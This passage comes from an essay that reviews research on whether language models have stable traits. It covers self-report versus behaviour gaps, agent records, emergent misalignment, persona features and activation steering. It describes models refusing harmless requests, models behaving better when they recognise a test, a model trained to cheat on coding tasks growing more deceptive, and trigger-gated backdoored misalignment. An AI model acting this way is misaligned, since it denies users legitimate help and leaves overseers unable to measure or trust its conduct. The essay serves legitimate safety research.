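In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) developed a questionnaire about things language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered 300 items 30 times each. Contreras grouped the answers to 240 of these items into five factors and found that each model's scores hardly changed from one run to another, with correlations of at least .965.

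To see whether the models' answers matched their behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests that gave models a chance to show the five traits, and collected five responses to each request from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Factor | Correlation between self-description and human ratings | Correlation between human ratings and AI judges' ratings |
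|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely predicted it. These descriptions had a correlation of .09 with the human ratings, so the best straight-line prediction from them would have a typical error 99.6% as large as that from assigning every model the average rating. For verbosity, the figure would be 92%. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

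Unreliable ratings cannot explain the gap, since Contreras estimates that they would still have allowed correlations of .55 to .78. A greater worry is that there were only 20 requests, and a model might describe its conduct accurately in general but behave unusually in those cases. But the self-descriptions also disagreed with each other. When Contreras compared direct statements with multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, the two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders.

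AI judges can also make models' self-descriptions look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings. A developer who checked a model's self-description only against another model's ratings might therefore conclude that it was accurate. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as a warning rather than an established effect.

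Other comparisons gave similar results. When Chang and colleagues asked eight models to rate their own kindness, Grok 4 gave itself full marks, though it came sixth in the judges' ranking. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came third.

Some self-descriptions are informative, however. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models that more strongly endorsed keeping their confidence well calibrated also adjusted it more reliably, with a correlation of .53 even when the questions and the task were in separate sessions. But on another task, the models that most strongly endorsed unbiased categorisation made the most stereotyped associations, with a correlation of about −.6. Ratings on general personality traits did not predict how a given model's behaviour would vary across conditions. Self-descriptions therefore seem more informative when the questions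 are about the specific behaviour being tested, but even then a tester could not know in advance whether the answers would match the behaviour.

The same work found that answering any questionnaire, even one unrelated to the task, changed what a model did next. If the trait belongs to the model's weights, this is unsurprising, because the earlier questions are part of the situation the model is responding to. But testers who measure a trait and then observe behaviour in the same conversation do not learn what the model would have done without the questionnaire.

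Schwitzgebel's account of traits assumes that people who fit one part of a stereotype tend to fit the rest. Describing oneself as cautious would ordinarily be a minor part of the stereotype for caution. If this self-description barely predicts the other parts in AI models, we should be wary of assuming that those parts go together as they do in people. For example, a model that is cautious about medical advice may not be cautious with files.

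### Advice in 2,262 dilemmas

Situational judgement tests avoid self-description by asking what someone should do in a particular case. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked her savings or her work schedule. Ten people chose between two courses of action in each dilemma. Each of 25 models gave its advice 20 times in its own words, and another model classified the answers.

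The models gave much more uniform advice than the people did. Where the people split about evenly, a model still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. Different models also agreed with one another in over 83% of cases.

This shows that a model tends to give the same answer when it faces the same dilemma again, which is a form of stability over time. It does not show stability across situations, because Taubenfeld and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each dilemma. A model that always recommended the impulsive option in half of the dilemmas and never in the other half would have perfect agreement, yet we could not call it impulsive or cautious. The instructions also told the models to commit to one option. Models often avoid choosing when users do not insist on a clear answer, so the results describe only part of their profiles.

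The agreement between models helps explain why studies may find so little difference between them. If ten models would all tell the user to book the trip, we can't tell them apart by their answers to that dilemma, however firmly each is disposed to give that advice. Psychologists have mostly studied traits by asking how people differ, but an AI developer may care more about a tendency that all current models share. In dilemmas where at least 80% of the people agreed, even some of the strongest models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases. For example, Grok 4 told the user to book the trip, although all ten people said she should wait.

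Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' advice with their self-ratings of what they tended to recommend. All 25 models' self-ratings for impulsiveness were below the middle of a seven-point scale, yet in dilemmas that divided people, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half of the time. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the halfway mark has no special meaning here. If the dilemmas had made impulsive choices less attractive, the same models might have recommended them only a third of the time. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others, which is better evidence of a mismatch.

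### What agents did at work

Advice shows only what a model says. AI agents also take actions, such as running commands or searching files, through software called a harness, which passes their commands to a computer and returns the results. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents working on 21 published benchmarks and selected 27,803 for analysis, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task.

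They began with 318 measurable features. Of these, 211 concerned actions, such as how often a step of planning follows a step of analysis. The other 107 concerned language, such as how often the agent writes "we". To separate the effect of the model from that of its surroundings, they assumed that:

feature = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + error

They estimated the task and harness effects and subtracted them, much as Shoda, Mischel and Wright had adjusted for how the children at the camp generally behaved in each situation. The features then had to pass three tests:

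1. When the researchers split the runs of each model on each task into two random halves, the averages of the halves had to agree, with a corrected correlation of at least .70. This left 179 features.
2. Models that showed more of the feature on one kind of task had to show more of it on others, with an average correlation of at least .30. This left 118.
3. At least 10% of the remaining variance in the feature had to lie between models, and not between runs of the same model. This left 79.

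The second test matters most for traits because it measures consistency across situations. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at .30 because correlations in research on human personality seldom exceed it. But they compared averages over many runs, which are steadier than single acts, so passing the test does not show that a model is as consistent as a person.

About 45% of the language features passed all three tests, compared with 15% of the action features. The way a model writes therefore seems to carry over from task to task more than the way it works. Because Zhao and colleagues kept only the consistent features, their results show that some differences between models are consistent, but most of the features they measured did not pass all three tests.

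They then looked for groups of features that rose and fell together, and found six factors, which they call planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Some of the names imply more than was measured. A "responsible" agent often uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", which is not evidence that it is trustworthy. A "planful" agent says what it will do next at almost every step.

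The planful factor also depends on a language model that labelled each step of each run. When Zhao and colleagues compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps, the agreement was .30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For planning, the agreement was .22, and the model applied the label to 22 steps while the person applied it to 11. An error that affected all agents equally would not create differences between them, but if the model applies the planning label more readily to certain styles of prose, the factor may partly measure style.

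Even a consistent difference between models may be of little help in predicting a single run. After adjusting for the task and the harness, differences between models accounted for 24% of the variance in the share of an agent's behaviour that consists of planning, leaving 76% unexplained. An average over many runs would be much easier to predict, as Fleeson found with people.

The adjustment is also limited because it assumes that a harness raises or lowers a feature by the same amount for every model. If one model plans more when a harness gives it a notepad and another plans less, subtracting the average effect hides the kind of if-then pattern that distinguishes one child at the camp from another.

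### New models under old names

Zhao and colleagues found that newer models tended to plan more (a correlation of .42 with release date) but score much lower on the responsible (−.68) and energetic (−.53) factors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most "responsible" models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the least. The Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 were among the most energetic and Claude Opus 4.8 among the least. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers now train models for agent work in ways that reward terse, planned execution over a conversational style.

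This is evidence against relying on a trait to survive from one generation to the next. It is less clear that it counts against a trait's stability under changes to its bearer. If the weights are the bearer, a new generation may be a different bearer. But for someone who uses the same product every day, the assistant has changed when a new model replaces the old one. These comparisons between separately released models can't show whether a trait would survive a small amount of further training.

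### Predicting behaviour outside the test

Stability across situations matters mainly because it would let us predict what a model will do in a new situation. We can treat the results of Chang and colleagues as a small trial of such prediction, though they did not set out to make predictions. They scored five models for kindness on three kinds of prompt: questions from an online forum, moral dilemmas about AI, and messages that volunteers had written to AI assistants.

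| Model | Score on forum questions | Difference on moral dilemmas | Difference on volunteers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | −24 | +1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | +8 | −70 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1478 | −45 | −75 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | +25 | +91 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | +49 | +29 |

If we had predicted that each model would score the same on the other prompts as it did on the forum questions in the first column, our average error would have been 30 points for the moral dilemmas and 53 for the volunteers' messages. If we had predicted 1492 for every model, their average on the forum questions, the errors would have been 36 and 62. Knowing how kind each model seemed on one set of prompts would therefore have reduced our error by about 15%. Gemini came first every time, but Grok moved from fourth on the forum questions to second on the volunteers' messages.

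Five models are too few to support a general estimate, and some of the error comes from chance variation in the scores. But the exercise shows that a useful claim of stability, for kindness or any other trait, should include an estimate of how far off predictions based on the trait are likely to be.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues successfully predicted behaviour on other tasks from a single benchmark, which is some evidence that better predictions are possible. However, the new failures that Lynch and colleagues found suggest that progress on one set of scenarios may not extend to the next. None of the studies of questionnaires, dilemmas and agent records described here predicted how a model would behave in public use and then checked the prediction against what happened.

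Rare behaviour is especially difficult to predict from tests. If a model does something harmful in one out of 10,000 conversations, a million conversations will contain about 100 cases, but 300 tests have only a 3% chance of containing even one. Repeating each test helps, but it still misses many rare responses. If a model gives a particular response to some dilemmas 1% of the time, testers who collect 20 answers to each dilemma, as in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, would miss that response in about 82% of those dilemmas.

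### When a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a profile built from tests harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2.8% of them. If it mistakes 5% of ordinary situations for tests, it will misbehave in about 9.6% of ordinary situations. The testers would therefore underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use by a factor of more than three, and running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

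On the profile view, whether a situation looks like a test is another feature that can affect the response, so the testers have observed too little of the model's profile. Whether to call the model well behaved is the same question as whether to call the bookkeeper who fears the auditors honest. On the basis view, the testers would want to know whether whatever produces the good behaviour in tests is also at work when the model does not suspect a test.

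The testers could try to separate the tests that the model recognised from those it did not. In the invented case, the unrecognised tests would give the right figure of 10%. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the testers may not be able to tell which tests those are. The unrecognised tests may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or asking for something more ordinary.

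Several of Brennan and Cheong's characters remarked that someone was testing them. The sceptical one did so most often, once asking whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Brennan and Cheong suggest that recognition may depend on the character and not only on the model. The characters may also have been equally able to recognise the tests, with the sceptical one saying so more often because its description made it suspicious. If two characters differ in how often they recognise a test, a difference in their test results might reflect that rather than a difference in how they treat users. The comments also became more frequent as the session went on, so the order of the prompts could affect the results.

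Using records of agents at work does not remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues analysed records from benchmarks, which some of the agents may have recognised as tests too.

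## Evidence for internal bases of traits in AI models

A model may recognise tests, but anyone who has its weights can gather evidence besides its behaviour. They can record the numbers it computes while answering, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a bookkeeper's brain.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, has 48 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token. We can treat each list as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction in that space specifies how much to change each number relative to the others. Researchers look for directions associated with something we can describe, such as flattery, and often call them features.

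Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way of finding directions for traits in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and the difference between the two sets of activations is the trait's persona vector:

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

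They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations *h* as it writes:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. If *v* is the vector for sycophancy, we would want to know whether it contributes both when the model praises a bad poem and when it agrees with a false medical claim.

### Four tests for an internal basis

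A feature should pass four tests before we call it the basis of a trait, or part of one:

1. Accompaniment: the feature is active when the trait shows itself, and much less active otherwise.
2. Intervention: strengthening the feature makes the behaviour more likely, and weakening it makes the behaviour less likely.
3. Prediction: the feature helps to predict behaviour in situations that researchers did not use to find it.
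4. Constancy: the feature keeps the same role when the situation changes.

An internal feature can accompany a trait without causing it, so removing the feature may leave the trait unchanged. Steering a model can show one way of producing a behaviour without showing what usually produces it. For example, enough alcohol would make almost any bookkeeper careless, but most careless bookkeepers are sober. Predicting a model's behaviour and knowing whether it will stay constant matter most in untested situations, where a different process may take over.

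### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave researchers a strong reason to look for shared bases. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this kind of training leads a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The broad effect, which they called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

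Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the training answers more probable. We would not expect training on insecure code to produce praise for dictators if the two had nothing in common inside the model. We could not tell from correlations between people's behaviours whether anything connected them, but here the researchers changed one behaviour and others changed as a result.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on good advice did not produce it. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

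To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, 2.1 million in this case, with only a few active at once. They took the 1,000 features that had become most active after the bad training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest is usually active during the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

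Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it first trained on. On this account, strengthening a villain is an easy way to make bad car advice more probable, but the villain also behaves badly in other ways. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Clemens Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) adds some support. It reports similar features in four open-weight models and traces them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering an aligned model with individual features made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

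The toxic persona feature passes the tests of accompaniment and intervention, but partly because Wang and colleagues selected features that did. A more impressive result is that the feature was still among the 100 whose activation rose most when they used only the training data and not the questions about misalignment.

### Removing and adding a suspected basis

Nadaf avoided some of this selection by looking for a basis before any bad training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after they were described as carefully cautious. The answer's wording was identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description. Nadaf reduced these differences to a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four fields of advice. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random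 ones would overlap by less than 0.001.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout training, none of its answers were. When the same number of random directions were removed instead, 27.5% were misaligned. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

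This is strong evidence from intervention, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. It may have removed the model's capacity to represent any bad character, in which case we learn less about what connects bad advice on one subject to bad advice on another. Removing the directions from a model that had already learned the bad advice eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or this method of removal may be too weak.

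Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition by editing the finished weights. To check whether one such edit had worked, he measured how strongly he had to steer the model before misaligned answers returned. A model that had lost the disposition should need stronger steering, but the edited model needed no more than the unedited one. This test helps distinguish a masked disposition from an absent one, which we often cannot do from ordinary behaviour.

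Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, which would almost never happen by chance if every head were equally likely to rank highly. Next, they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model.

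| Copy trained on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sporting advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, though these figures come from only nine prompts. All three copies also started from the same weights, so the result does not show whether other models use corresponding heads.

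### Other explanations for the breadth

Nadaf contrasts the shared-persona explanation with an account on which the breadth is a by-product of training. On this account, fine-tuning changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The shared directions existed before the bad training, which counts against this account, but some of Nadaf's results favour it. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code for educational purposes did so 4.5–8.0% of the time, so he did not reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues had found. The first step of training on harmless conversation also pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more directly than the first step on insecure code.

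Another possibility is that almost any fine-tuning weakens the good behaviour that developers added late in training. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured what happened to the others. When they also trained the models on data designed to raise no trait in particular, Qwen3.5-9B still refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for users. Across all the fine-tunings on examples, the model tended to move back towards how it behaved before its developers trained it as an assistant, with a correlation of .88 across traits.

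Drift probably explains part of the effect, but not why bad advice does so much more damage than good advice. After Nadaf trained the model on bad data from four fields, 26.9% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after training on a similar amount of harmless data.

The responses might also be linked to one another without a single source, as in the network model of human traits. The removal experiments make this less likely for emergent misalignment, because suppressing a few directions would probably not stop every effect at once if the links ran through many separate parts of the model. The links might, however, all pass through those few directions.

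### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines something closer to a model's ordinary character than emergent misalignment, which researchers create on purpose. The researchers, some of them from Anthropic, had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. For each model, they took the average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted the average across the roles it fully adopted. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, runs from characters unlike an AI assistant to the assistant that the developers trained.

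Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human name and past. Steering towards it made them less likely to comply when a prompt cast them as a character who would help with something harmful. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

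Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting a minimum, *τ*, for how far along the axis the activations could lie:

*h* → *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3*v*, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. Enforcing this minimum in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

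The intervention evidence for the axis is therefore good, but it is less clear that a position on it is a trait. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, so a model can be at one end in one reply and well away from it a few replies later. Its position is more like a mood than a lasting characteristic. The model's tendency to move along the axis in response to certain messages does last, and to find the basis of that tendency, one would have to identify what in the weights produces the movement.

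### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Features have had some success at predicting misalignment. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was already more active, but Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers in their tests. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model they had trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive than before.

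Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question. The first reply's position on the assistant axis correlated at .39 to .52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second question, accounting for about 15–27% of the variance. This is a fair test of prediction because the researchers had not used the harmful questions to find the axis. But distance from the assistant is not enough to identify the character a model has adopted, since a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel even though the two are about equally far away.

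Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before the training that made it misaligned could help predict how misaligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers could use these activations to decide which questions to check first.

The most accurate forecasts, however, have come from behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so in others. The rates followed a simple rule:

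Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If *a* is −1 and *b* is 0.6 (made-up values), the predicted rate of unsafe answers in the new field is about 16% for a model that gives them in 50% of medical cases, and about 34% for a model that gives them in 84%.

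For each pair of fields, one line fitted all five models well. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Hunter and colleagues similarly found that the best predictor of how training one trait would change a model's other traits was how the same training had changed them in other models, with a correlation of .71.

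Neither forecast uses information about activations. A profile theorist could fairly point out that knowing how other models behave has so far been more useful than knowing which features are active. But forecasts based on other models' behavior can't help with situations too dangerous to test any model in, which is where evidence about an internal basis would be most valuable.

### Features that do not carry over

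Several findings suggest that features can lose their role when the task changes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), vectors that reliably produced a writing style in the setting where researchers extracted them often had a different effect on emails and summaries. Some styles became much weaker, and one, tweet style, became stronger. Writing styles are modest traits, and we should be cautious about generalising from them to honesty.

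*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers meant to detect a behaviour from a model's activations, on small Llama models. Datasets of sycophantic answers fell into two clusters. Probes trained on one dataset worked very well on others in the same cluster but poorly on those in the other cluster. In these models, the term "sycophancy" may therefore cover two dispositions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) similarly found that, in economic games, the activation direction for acting generously was partly separate from the one for expecting generosity from others.

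A direction in a model's activations can correlate with a trait without controlling it very well. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found directions for the Big Five personality traits that worked well as probes but less well for steering.

Even when steering works, it may change more than the researcher intended. Lu and colleagues found that strong steering away from the assistant persona often made models speak in a mystical, theatrical style. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) proposes measuring such effects by steering one behaviour at a time and recording how much every other behaviour changes as the steering gets stronger. It also notes that a side effect can appear only in situations that allow it. For example, a researcher who steers a model towards confidence and tests it only on arithmetic will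 not find out whether it has also become ruder.

Triggers are a more serious problem for constancy. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present, and the model showed broader misalignment only with that trigger. If a persona feature produces the misalignment, it may be inactive whenever the trigger is absent. A tester who didn't know the trigger could examine the feature in thousands of ordinary conversations and find nothing wrong.

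The following table grades the main candidates by the four tests.

| Candidate | Accompaniment | Intervention | Prediction | Constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature (Wang and colleagues) | Strong | Strong | Some: rises before tests find misalignment | Good across kinds of bad training, but researchers knew what to look for |
| Reckless-speaker directions (Nadaf) | Strong | Strong during training, partial afterwards | Not tested directly | Good across four fields in one model |
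| Shared attention heads (Haseeb and Tahir) | Good | Good, on nine prompts | Not tested | Good across three copies of one model |
| Assistant axis (Lu and colleagues) | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Partial: same position, different characters |

### The same trait with different bases

Even if a feature passes all four tests in one model, the same trait may have a different basis in another. One of the five models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, Falcon Mamba, has no attention heads, yet it lay on roughly the same lines as the others. Its unsafe advice therefore cannot come from attention heads, the kind of component that Haseeb and Tahir identified in Qwen. This is a case of multiple realisation, like elasticity, which has different bases in rubber and metal.

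The same trait may also have different internal bases within one model. Hunter and colleagues increased the same traits in two ways, by training on examples and by rewarding answers that showed the trait. The side effects of the two methods correlated at only .42, which suggests that the methods did not always strengthen the same internal basis.

Hunter and colleagues also compared patterns in behaviour with patterns in activations. Traits that rose and fell together in behaviour formed three groups, which were much the same in all three models. In an earlier version of the experiment, they trained 24 copies of a smaller model, each to show a different trait, and recorded how each copy's activations shifted. About half of each shift was common to all the copies. After they removed this common part, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in their activations than random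 pairs. Only one of the six groups of traits found in that version's behavioural results reappeared in the activations.

This counts against the idea that every cluster of behaviour reflects a matching direction. But the shifts were measured on neutral prompts, which gave little occasion for the traits to appear. A feature for spitefulness might be inactive during a neutral question even in a very spiteful model.

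Different directions can also have the same effect in a single model. Suppose an activation has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and later layers use only their sum. Adding 2 to *x*, adding 2 to *y* and adding 1 to each move the activation in different directions, but all three raise the sum by 2 and so change the answer in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many distinct directions produced nearly the same behaviour in two models. It concludes that steering works but does not by itself show which direction represents a trait.

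A trait may have an internal basis even if nobody has found one. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method failed to extract directions for some traits, but that researchers could bring out such a trait with a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

### What kind of property a feature is

A model has activations only while it is processing text, but we might still correctly call it sycophantic when nobody is running it, just as a glass on a shelf is fragile. Activations therefore cannot be the lasting basis of a trait. By the 1982 definition, the basis would be whatever in the model combines with the prompt to produce the flattery, including the weights that activate the feature and the later weights that respond to it. An active feature is more like a crack spreading through a struck glass than the structure that lets the crack spread. It also resembles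 what Alston called an activated desire, with the latent desire stored in the weights.

The weights look like a categorical property, at least if we attribute the trait to them rather than to the deployed system or the character. We can list their values without mentioning what the model would do. We can also list the numbers that make up a direction, but calling it the "toxic persona" feature describes its role. In a model with different later layers, the same numbers might do nothing or make the model write in French. The power to produce misaligned answers belongs to the direction together with the layers that respond to it.

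Some features may only summarise a profile. A persona vector is the difference between two sets of average activations, and researchers can calculate one for any two sets of text. If a vector distinguishes sycophantic answers from others but steering with it has no effect, it only summarises part of what happens when a model is sycophantic, as a test score summarises behaviour. The toxic persona feature and Nadaf's directions are more than summaries, because changing them changes what the model does.

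How we would describe these findings depends on which of the four forms of the basis view we accept. Suppose a Qwen model and Falcon Mamba are equally prone to give unsafe advice. For Armstrong, the disposition in each model is the structure in its weights that produces the advice, so the models have two different properties that we call by one name. For Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, the models share one property, that of having some structure or other that produces the advice. On their view, researchers who trace the advice to certain weights in Qwen have found the basis of the trait but not the trait itself, which Falcon Mamba shares.

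Mumford could say that both models have the trait and that each model's instance of it is its own structure. Nadaf's results make it hard to identify that structure exactly. If removing the shared directions from a trained model leaves most of the misalignment, other routes may be enough to produce some of the same answers, and we would have to decide whether those routes belong to the same instance.

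Philosophers who accept powers without a categorical basis, such as Molnar, Ellis and Bird, need not count a model's traits among them. They can agree that the model's disposition depends on its weights and ask only whether the electrical properties of the chips that store those weights are ultimately powers. A persona might still be a disposition that underlies other dispositions, as a standing motive might underlie the bookkeeper's honesty. The experiments fit this, because strengthening one persona changes many kinds of answer at once, but they do not show that the persona has no further basis in the weights.
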